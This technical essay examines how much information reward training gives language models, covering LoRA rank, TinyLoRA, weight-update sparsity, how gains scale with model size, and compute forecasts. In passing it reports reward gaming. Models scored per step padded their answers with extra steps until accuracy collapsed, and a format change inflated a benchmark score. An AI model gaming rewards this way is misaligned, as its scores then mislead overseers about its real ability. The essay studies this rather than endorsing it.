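In LoRA, the matrix B has d rows and r columns, the matrix A has r rows and k columns, r is the rank and α is a constant. Training changes only A and B, so it adjusts r · (d + k) parameters instead of d · k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 and about 524,000 at rank 64. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

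At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Their product adds the pattern in B to the output, in proportion to how closely the input matches the pattern in A. Each additional rank adds another row and column.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and searched for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison at a single rate could favour either method.

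They first trained models on example answers, making one pass through an instruction-following dataset and part of a reasoning dataset. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank LoRA followed that curve at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank. One would expect this if the small matrices were running out of capacity, although they kept learning less efficiently after that point.

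When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise. A larger experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for different ranks were almost identical, and the model learned to check its work and backtrack with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. These results are expected from the storage argument, since even rank 1 had room for all 320,000 bits that the rewards in the first experiment could have supplied.

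The location of the parameters also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, training 250 million parameters in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, gave worse results than training 240 million in the other main layers.

### When the rank does matter

Some experiments have found that low ranks learn more slowly on some tasks. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort names alphabetically, and rank 1 did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. But when the model had to put shuffled sentences back in order, with a reward only for a perfect answer, ranks 1 and 4 learned clearly more slowly than ranks 16 and 64 over 100 steps. Long mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. The low-rank runs were still improving when they stopped, so kalomaze suspects they might have caught up.

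The scaling of the update could account for some of this. Thinking Machines divide BA by r and argue that early learning then hardly depends on the rank. BA is a sum of r terms whose first updates are the same on average, so dividing by r keeps the early update from growing with r. kalomaze found that this scaling slowed the higher ranks, and divided by √r instead. If Thinking Machines are right, the rank-64 runs started with about eight times the effective learning rate of the rank-1 runs. kalomaze did not tune the learning rate separately for each rank, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the low ranks lacked capacity or just learned at a lower rate.

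A higher rank can also greatly reduce accuracy. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent at ranks 1 and 4, 73.1 per cent at rank 64, 4.7 per cent at rank 128 and 2.3 per cent at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 8 billion parameters, still worked, so spare capacity can't be the cause of the drop.

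The problem seems to be optimisation. The collapsed updates were concentrated in a few directions, even though the high rank allowed many more. QuanTA, which builds the update from small linked blocks of numbers, reached 84.0 per cent while training less than 0.6 per cent of the parameters. Thinking Machines had seen no collapse at high ranks in a different training set-up. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why low ranks are safer. In short runs with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, a higher rank let the model drift further from its original behaviour.

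### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues devised TinyLoRA to go far below the 3 million parameters of rank-1 LoRA. It starts by approximating each matrix W as a product U · S · Vᵀ, where U and V contain the strongest patterns in W and S contains their strengths. The update is then

W′ = W + U · S · (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) · Vᵀ.

The P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are trained, and many of the model's matrices can share them, so training can change as few as one number in total.

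One experiment used GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters. Before this training, the model solved 76 per cent of the test problems. With 13 trainable parameters, it solved 91 per cent after reward training and 83 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. With 120, it solved 95 per cent and 84 per cent respectively. Supervised fine-tuning needed at least a million trainable parameters to work well.

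The update's thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits. The model made 90,000 attempts, four at each problem in each of three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. Since each problem has a single correct answer, its twelve attempts could supply at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7, bits, which lowers the total to about 28,000. The rewards could therefore have supplied over a hundred times as much information as the update could hold. Accuracy rose when the update grew to 120 parameters, or 1,920 bits, so the size or flexibility of the update limited the smallest model, not the supply of bits.

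The gain of 15 points may overstate how much the model learned. In a second set of results, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, a figure they took from another team's evaluation. By that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points. A model can score lower under one evaluation than another just because it gives its answers in the wrong format, and changing a few parameters might be enough to fix that.

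The second set of results covers GSM8K and five harder tests, and the model trained on harder problems. The table shows how much of the gain from full fine-tuning the small updates achieved, averaged over all six tests:

| Model | Untrained score | Score with a small update | Score with full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16 parameters) | 48.0 | 29% |
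| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 46.1 (504 parameters) | 48.0 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13 parameters) | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 54.4 (392 parameters) | 55.2 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 52.8 (392 parameters) | 59.5 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 55.0 (100,352 parameters) | 59.5 | 80% |

The mathematics model is the main exception. With 392 parameters it was 6.7 points behind full fine-tuning, and with 100,352 it was 4.5 points behind. More than half of the 6.7-point gap comes from two short competition tests, one with only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The scores for full fine-tuning also come from the other team.

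Llama models needed updates about ten times as large as Qwen models did to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85 per cent on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five.

### Does a denser signal need a higher rank?

Morris and colleagues attribute the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to its dense signal, which makes the model store irrelevant details of the worked solutions. But the model also did not write those solutions, unlike the answers it is rewarded for, and a tiny update may not be enough to make it imitate someone else's style.

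On-policy distillation separates the two differences. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own attempt, and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. In the version described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the score for each token is

log π_teacher − log π_student,

where each π is the probability that the model in question gives to that token. If the student gave a token 50 per cent and the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the score is negative and training makes the token less likely. The signal is thus as dense as in supervised fine-tuning, but the text is the student's own.

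Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combined this method with TinyLoRA. On mathematics, the combination produced about 10 per cent more reward on average than training TinyLoRA directly on rewards for the same number of steps. A dense signal can therefore work well with a tiny update. This makes it more likely that supervised fine-tuning did badly in the TinyLoRA experiments because of where its text came from rather than how dense its signal was.

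The storage argument still predicts that a denser signal needs more parameters once there is enough of it. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project from 2026, set out to test this. Gernitis trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with three kinds of signal. The first was a reward for a correct final answer. The second was a score for every step of the working, from a separate model that estimated whether the step was on the right track. The third was on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The model solved 37.5 per cent of the test problems before training. Each figure below is the average of three runs:

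| Rank | Reward for final answer | Step scores, at their best | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Rank made no consistent difference with any of the signals, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity prediction is false. But the runs were too short to show that. Each had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so the teacher scored at most 2.5 million tokens. Rank-1 LoRA adds roughly a million parameters to this model, enough to store about 2 million bits. To fill that capacity, the scores would have had to supply nearly a bit per token, and they probably supplied much less, because student and teacher agree on most tokens. Rank 1 should therefore be enough for all three signals if the storage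 argument is right. The test also had only 100 problems, so the result of a single run is uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

With step scores, accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40 and then fell to zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The training method added up the scores for all the remaining steps in an answer, so the model could raise its total by writing more steps. The updates became about nine times as large as usual, and the answers grew until they reached the length limit before giving a final result. The scoring model did not have the correct answer, so it kept giving high scores to steps that looked plausible.

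Distillation was stable despite its denser signal, but it raised accuracy by only about 5 points. Gernitis attributes the small gain to the fact that distillation trains the model to imitate the teacher rather than to answer correctly.

Thinking Machines Lab trained on far more data, and in its experiments the rank did make a difference. After supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems with solutions, rank-32 LoRA was 13 per cent behind full fine-tuning on AIME problems. After a further stage of on-policy distillation, it was 6 per cent behind. Lack of capacity may explain the first gap, but the second is not evidence that distillation needs a high rank, since distillation narrowed an existing gap.

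In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on rewards with rank-128 LoRA, then used it as the teacher for the base model it had started from. The student matched the teacher in under 10 steps, while reward training had taken 70. This is a more than sevenfold reduction, but far smaller than the factor of a thousand or more that one would expect from comparing bits per attempt.

They think reward training uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy and little to store it. The student could skip the search because its teacher had already done it. It could come close to the teacher's score by practising on a single problem, with 5,120 attempts. If the teacher had mainly learned facts about particular problems, one problem could hardly have been enough.

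### Learning a skill or releasing one

A general strategy might take few bits to store because the model already has most of the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen already had the mathematical knowledge, and that training only had to change the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Qwen's pretraining may also have included problems similar to those in GSM8K, which would help explain why Llama needed larger updates.

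Gernitis's results fit this explanation. Before training, on a set of problems larger than the test set, the model solved 30 per cent in a single random attempt, 53.5 per cent at least once in four attempts and 64 per cent at least once in eight. After training on final-answer rewards, it solved about 53 per cent of the test set at the first attempt. Reward training seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time.

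The results at rank 1 don't depend on Qwen's pretraining. Thinking Machines chose Llama for their first reward experiments because Qwen's developers had included data that improved mathematical performance. But Llama must also have solved some problems before training, or there would have been no successes to reward. When Kazakov and Javat trained a Llama model on their very hard problems, the best LoRA reached only 2.7 per cent. They suggest that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3-8B had more than twice as much as Llama. The low score could also arise because a model that almost never succeeds gets very little information from its rewards.

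Material that is new to a model seems to need larger updates. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on the company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18 to 43 per cent, and LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a larger difference for multi-step procedures. LoRA scored 2.54 at rank 32 and 2.10 at rank 128, and the score at rank 128 was about half that of full fine-tuning. The drop at the higher rank suggests that a shortage of parameters was not the only problem.

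Both of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they differ from the reward experiments in the kind of signal as well as in how new the material was to the model. None of the reward experiments varied the size of the update for a skill the model clearly lacked. They show that a small update can make good use of existing abilities, but not how large an update a new ability would need.

### How many weights change in full fine-tuning

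Another approach is to let every parameter change and count how many do. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reward training and related methods left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the parameters unchanged (86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), compared with 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

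Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from reward training had over 99 per cent of the maximum rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. A matrix can be almost entirely zeros and still have the highest possible rank if its nonzero entries fill the diagonal, because no row is then a combination of the others. A rank-1 update can change every entry, but its rows are all multiples of a single row. The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the original runs and did at least as well overall.

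Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change to a parameter w disappears if it is smaller than about |w|/256. For a parameter of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reward training, one step moves a parameter by about 0.000003, so a visible change would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

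Training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the model's parameters alongside the 16-bit one, and its extra precision lets small updates add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both copies of a 30-billion-parameter model. In a typical step, about 0.6 per cent of the 16-bit parameters changed, compared with more than 99 per cent of the 32-bit ones. Reward training was adjusting nearly every parameter, but mostly by amounts too small to change its 16-bit value.

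In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of published models using a method that accounts for rounding. Reward training left 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. This difference mostly disappeared when they raised the learning rate. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of changed parameters also grows as reward training continues. The number of changed parameters therefore depends on the learning rate, the number format and the length of training, as well as on what the model learns.

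Rounding doesn't explain which parameters change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base model on different data. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed parameters was typically about 0.58, where 1 means identical sets, compared with about 0.43 by chance. They attribute the extra overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates towards certain parameters.

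Sparse rewards are probably not the cause either, because Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse changes after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, which gives feedback at every token. They think the changes are sparse mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would already write, so its behaviour needs to change less.

The number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how much a model learned from its rewards. About 94 billion of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters changed, but its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or one bit for roughly every 18,000 changed parameters. Most of the detail in the update therefore came from the model's own text and structure.

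### A small update is not a small model

The TinyLoRA experiments show that reward training can improve a large model by changing very few parameters, but a small model would not have done as well. On the six mathematics tests, fine-tuning all 3.1 billion parameters of the smaller Qwen2.5-Instruct model raised its average score from 32.7 to 48.0. Training only 13 parameters of the larger model raised its average from 40.3 to 50.1. Reward training could build on the abilities behind the larger model's higher starting score.

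Morris and colleagues also found that they could train fewer parameters in larger Qwen2.5 models and still reach 95 per cent of the best performance. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. The researchers expect that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trainable ones for many tasks. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if a small amount of reward information called for a small model.

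The form of TinyLoRA helps explain the result. Its 13 numbers adjust the strength of patterns that pretraining has already put into the model's matrices, and a larger model has more useful patterns to adjust. The numbers do not contain a method for solving word problems, and their 208 bits describe only the difference between the base model and the trained model.

Zhu, Alur and Kang use the same distinction to prove a guarantee about new problems. If an update takes C bits to describe and the model trains on m problems, its expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind is, with high probability, at most about

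√(C · ln 2 / 2m)

below its accuracy on the training problems, apart from some smaller terms. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about 10 percentage points. For rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a number far above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, although the model may still do well.

To get updates small enough for a useful guarantee, the researchers first trained a model on rewards with ordinary LoRA and then distilled the result into TinyLoRA. The compressed update kept 84 to 97 per cent of the original's accuracy and on average took up about one 15,000th of the space. The larger update helped training reach a good solution, even though a far smaller one could store most of it. The formula for the guarantee does not include the size of the base model, because the base model's parameters were fixed before the reward training began.

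## Do larger language models gain more from reward training?

Tiny updates worked best in the largest models, which suggests that larger models gain more from the same rewards. Several teams have tested this by giving models of different sizes the same reward training.

The widest comparison comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. They measured the error rate L, the share of 500 new problems that a model got wrong, and fitted

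log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N).

C is the compute spent on reward training, and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The learning efficiency k is the steepness of the line. It rises with model size N towards a limit K and reaches half of that limit when N equals N₀, which is 13 billion parameters in one of the fits. The table applies that fit to the base models, which had no earlier training in following instructions:

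| Parameters | Solved after reward training | Fall in error rate per tenfold compute | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 1% | – |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 6% | 7 points |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 10% | 19 points |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 15% | 25 points |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 20% | 33 points |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 23% | 31 points |

The figures in the last column are rough because they come from a second formula, which Tan and colleagues fitted to only the first 30 per cent of each run. Both columns rise steeply up to 32 billion parameters and then flatten. A law fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion model well. Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same formula, with a lower value of the limit K.

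With equal compute, the larger model did better in almost every comparison. The exception was at low compute budgets, where the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model could take more than twice as many training steps for the same compute, and the larger model overtook it only at higher budgets.

This differs greatly from CoinRun and Dota 2, where the best networks for the available compute had well under a million parameters. But the comparison favours larger models because it counts only the compute for reward training and leaves out pretraining, which takes more compute for larger models. The efficiency measure also favours models that are already good. A 5-point gain in accuracy reduces the error rate by about a twentieth if the model starts at 5 per cent correct, but by a tenth if it starts at 50 per cent.

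### A ceiling on what rewards can add

A straight line on these scales would eventually bring the error rate close to zero. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained for long enough to see the improvement level off. They describe the pass rate R after compute C by an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. A model with 8 billion parameters had an estimated ceiling of 64.5 per cent and an estimated B of 1.70. With that B, the model makes 91 per cent of its possible gain by four times C_mid and 98 per cent by ten times C_mid.

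The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent.

They then repeated the training with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has several times as many in total. Its ceiling was much higher, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reward-training compute. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

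A model's ceiling can also change with the precision of its calculations. In an earlier version of the method, calculating the 8-billion-parameter model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised its ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The rewards and the number of parameters were the same, so a shortage of either did not cause the lower ceiling.

Shorter runs may not reveal the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted very well. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

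### The larger model's head start

A larger model from the same family usually knows more before reward training begins, so it solves more of the training problems. Patel's formula gives 0.14 bits per result for a smaller model that passes 2 per cent of the time, and 0.88 bits for a larger one that passes 30 per cent of the time. The larger model therefore gets about six times as much information from the same number of attempts.

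GRPO widens the gap because a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its attempts fail. This happens 85 per cent of the time at a pass rate of 2 per cent, but only 6 per cent of the time at a pass rate of 30 per cent. Tan and colleagues sorted their problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them, so the smallest models probably spent much of their training on problems that gave them almost no signal.

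In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the starting pass rate also changes the best way to train. They used one model to sort problems into an easy set, which it solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most once in sixteen attempts. They varied the number of attempts per problem, the number of problems per batch and the number of updates, while holding the total number of attempts fixed.

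The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, at 512 on the easy set and at a lower number on the hard set. The model never solved many of the hard problems, so it did better with fewer attempts per problem and more updates, learning from the problems it could sometimes solve.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same general pattern in two other models, but the best number of attempts differed, and they suggest that starting ability explains the difference. All three models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so this isn't a test of size. Still, because the best number can differ between models, a study that uses the same number of attempts for every model size may favour some sizes over others.

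A clean test would need to give large and small models the same starting ability. One way is to pretrain the small model on more text until its loss matches the large model's. Another is to give each model its own problems, chosen so that their pass rates match and replaced as the models improve. The larger model would then be practising on harder material, however. In both cases, the models should have the same kind of pretraining data, the same number of attempts and updates, and settings tuned separately for each size. The test should not equalize compute instead, because the larger model would then get fewer attempts.

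### Separating size from pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closest to this test. They pretrained language models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They ran this reward training on 36 combinations of model size (20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters) and amount of pretraining.

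The pretraining loss predicted the score after reward training very well, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest amount of compute they considered. Their law has the form

R = f(loss) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. At that reference, two models with the same pretraining loss get the same predicted score, whatever their sizes.

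The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in reward-training compute. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The ranges come from refitting the law with one model size left out each time. Extra parameters therefore seem to help a little when the amount of pretraining data is fixed, but the data matters more. By this law, a larger model that reached the same loss as a smaller one on much less data could improve more slowly during reward training.

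Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model, because larger models would have needed far more compute to level off. Its ceiling also depended on the amount of pretraining, ranging from 12 to 47 per cent. Someone comparing two versions of this model without knowing their sizes might easily have attributed the difference to parameter count.

They saw the same pattern when they pretrained a model with a billion parameters mostly on mathematical text. At this one size, versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster during reward training.

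Shen and colleagues also counted the compute for pretraining, which Tan and colleagues had left out. They used their scaling law to find the best combination of model size, pretraining and reward training for each total compute budget. The best share of compute for reward training rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. For a given amount of pretraining compute, the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what Hoffmann's formula, refitted to chess, gives for pretraining alone. Adding reward training, whose signal is very sparse, therefore did not make a smaller model preferable. This result is an extrapolation from small models playing chess, and the law was least accurate when it predicted the 680-million-parameter model from the smaller ones.

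Other recent comparisons are harder to interpret. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal compute, using LoRA. Larger models therefore had fewer attempts and updates, and the best choice depended on the budget, the reward and the test. They used only two attempts per problem, so with a pass-or-fail reward, a problem gave GRPO a learning signal only when exactly one attempt succeeded. This happens 4 per cent of the time when the pass rate is 2 per cent, and 42 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent.

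*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, so every size starts at 50 per cent. After training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters won 54.6 per cent of the comparisons and one with 14 billion won 75.2 per cent. The reward came from comparing pairs of answers against written criteria, not from a pass-or-fail check. The paper's hypothesis was that larger models would gain more because the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it writes them tends to grow with size. If so, the larger models may have had a better reward signal as well as more parameters.

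A newer small model can also catch up with an older, larger one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), reward training raised a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent on questions that required searching for information. An earlier-generation model with 3 billion parameters went from 19.9 to 34.1 per cent. The smaller model gained more, but the two runs also differed in their rewards, training recipes and search material, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about parameter count alone.

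### Why a few bits can change so much

If pretraining provides most of the ability, the rewards may only have to select from it. Millidge uses this idea to explain how so few reward bits can produce large gains, arguing that all the bits in a reward concern success at the task, while most next-token bits do not.

Millidge compares the effect to the sudden drop in loss that often occurs when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining. The loss drops because smaller updates average out more of the noise and let the model pick up finer patterns. Reward training concentrates this improvement on one kind of task instead of spreading it over a huge variety of predictions, as pretraining does, so he expects the gains to be large but narrow.

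Tan and colleagues' results fit that expectation. Training on mathematics improved performance on other mathematics tests, both easy and hard, but did little for programming or science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Millidge's view that rewards can change a model only a little also explains why developers often add a "mid-training" stage, in which the model predicts text that resembles the behaviour they want to reward. This raises the pass rate and leaves the model less to learn from rewards.

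Patel agrees that reward bits are unusually valuable. Internet text is only indirectly related to doing useful work, and even when it contains instructions for a task, it rarely shows how to notice and correct mistakes along the way. It also can't show a model how to use its own odd mix of strengths. But Patel objects that these bits are available only when the model both succeeds and fails fairly often. Khatri and colleagues found something similar at high success rates. Their model reached a higher ceiling when they stopped training it on problems it already solved at least 90 per cent of the time.

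Some gains seem to need fewer bits than the rewards supply. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how scoring programs find a model's answer. Asked a multiple-choice science question, a base model wrote that the answer was B, and its reward-trained successor put the same B in a box. One public scoring program reported a gain of 30.6 percentage points on 500 such questions. A program that looks for the box can mistake a new format for new knowledge, and learning where to write an answer takes very little information.

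*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews other evidence of this kind. In one experiment, training on a single problem produced most of the gain from a full dataset. In others, rewards unrelated to correctness produced much of the usual gain, as did training a model to be more confident. Those results are hard to reconcile with Millidge's account, since a reward unrelated to correctness contains no bits about the task. The improvement must have come from tendencies the model already had, which almost any such training would strengthen.

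But selection is only part of the explanation. In the chess experiments, reward training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5 per cent, and it sometimes strengthened wrong moves. The larger models became more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but their chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

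### The parity experiments

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple task to show why the two stages work well together. The model receives 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Multiplying them one at a time is easy, but learning to give the product in a single step is extremely hard for a neural network. The task resembles the light-bulb problem, except that all 50 switches matter.

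A quarter of the answers in the training data were long and gave the running product after each number. The rest were short and gave only the final product. Small transformers trained on this mixture by next-token prediction soon learned to write correct long answers, but they never learned to calculate the short ones, so their short answers were guesses.

The models also learned how common each kind was, and wrote a long answer a quarter of the time. This gives a success rate of

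0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%.

When Tsilivis and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next token, it gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after nearly 13 million examples. Models succeeded when more than about a third of the answers in the data were long. To see why, suppose a share p of the answers are long. The first number matches the first input in all of the long answers, which are a share p of the data, and in half of the short answers, which are a share (1 − p)/2 and end there. After a match, the model is therefore more likely to continue than to stop only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p is more than one third.

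Reward training then raised accuracy from chance to 100 per cent almost immediately. Long answers always succeed and short ones succeed half the time, so training on the successes doubles the odds of a long answer. Odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3, so 40 per cent of answers are long, which is already above the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p.

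Next-token prediction taught the model how to multiply, but it also taught it to imitate a mixture in which most answers are short. More examples of the same mixture would not change its preference for short answers. Millidge's main point about the objective holds, although the obstacle here is what the model is trained to do, which is not quite the noise he describes. A larger model would not have solved the problem either. Tsilivis and colleagues note that even a shallow transformer can represent the product, and that the problem was too few examples.

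Reward training has the opposite weakness. A network that had learned nothing would have less than a one in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing all 50 running products correctly. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to rewards too early in pretraining, the model's answers grew longer, but it sometimes still failed.

The experiments only partly support Patel's view. At a success rate of 62.5 per cent, each result carries 0.95 bits, so the model was in the range where rewards are informative. But a model that only guesses +1 or −1 succeeds half the time and receives a full bit from every result. Although that bit reveals the correct answer, the model still can't learn the rule in any reasonable time. A moderate success rate helps only if some successes come from a method the model can repeat.

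Tsilivis and colleagues themselves added the long answers to the data, so the experiment doesn't show how often internet text contains a usable demonstration of a hard task. They also saw the same behaviour in number multiplication and in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

### Training on a model's own successes

Millidge supports his account by claiming that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts does worse than policy gradients, but the two methods are similar. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the simplest policy-gradient update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and doesn't use the failures. Fine-tuning on those successful attempts gives the same update, apart from its scale, if the current model has just generated them. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes the tokens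 of failed attempts less likely. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update and can make the update less noisy. Any large difference in results should therefore come mostly from noise, out-of-date attempts or training settings, rather than from different objectives.

In a controlled comparison, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO beat a single round of fine-tuning on the base model's successes by 10.9 percentage points. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each using attempts from the latest model, reduced the gap to 7.7 points. That is what Millidge would predict, but GRPO also refreshed its attempts 300 times, made more of them, used a higher learning rate and learned from failures. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

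With more careful tuning, the gap can be small. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested RAFT, a method that trains only on correct attempts, and found that it matched or beat PPO. An improved version came close to the best results. The paper attributes most of GRPO's benefit to ignoring problems where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and finds the value of learning from failures less clear than researchers had assumed.

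In the parity task, fine-tuning on successes also reached 100 per cent accuracy in most set-ups. It became unstable when the model sampled its answers very randomly and the reward checked only the final number, because lucky guesses then counted as successes and the training did not penalise failures.

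## What follows for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much compute future training runs will need, and sparse feedback can raise that amount by many orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify this effect. She used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her framework, sparse feedback increases the compute needed to train the model without making the model smaller.

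### A multiplier for slow feedback

Cotra's formula is

training compute = F · H · K · P^α.

P is the number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of samples needed to train a model of that size. F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second (three or four words, for a reader). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample.

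AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of H as the average amount of data a model must process to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This definition therefore covers sparse and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by an Epoch AI researcher, contrasts balancing a pole on one hand, which gives feedback in under a second, with running a company, where feedback can take months or years.

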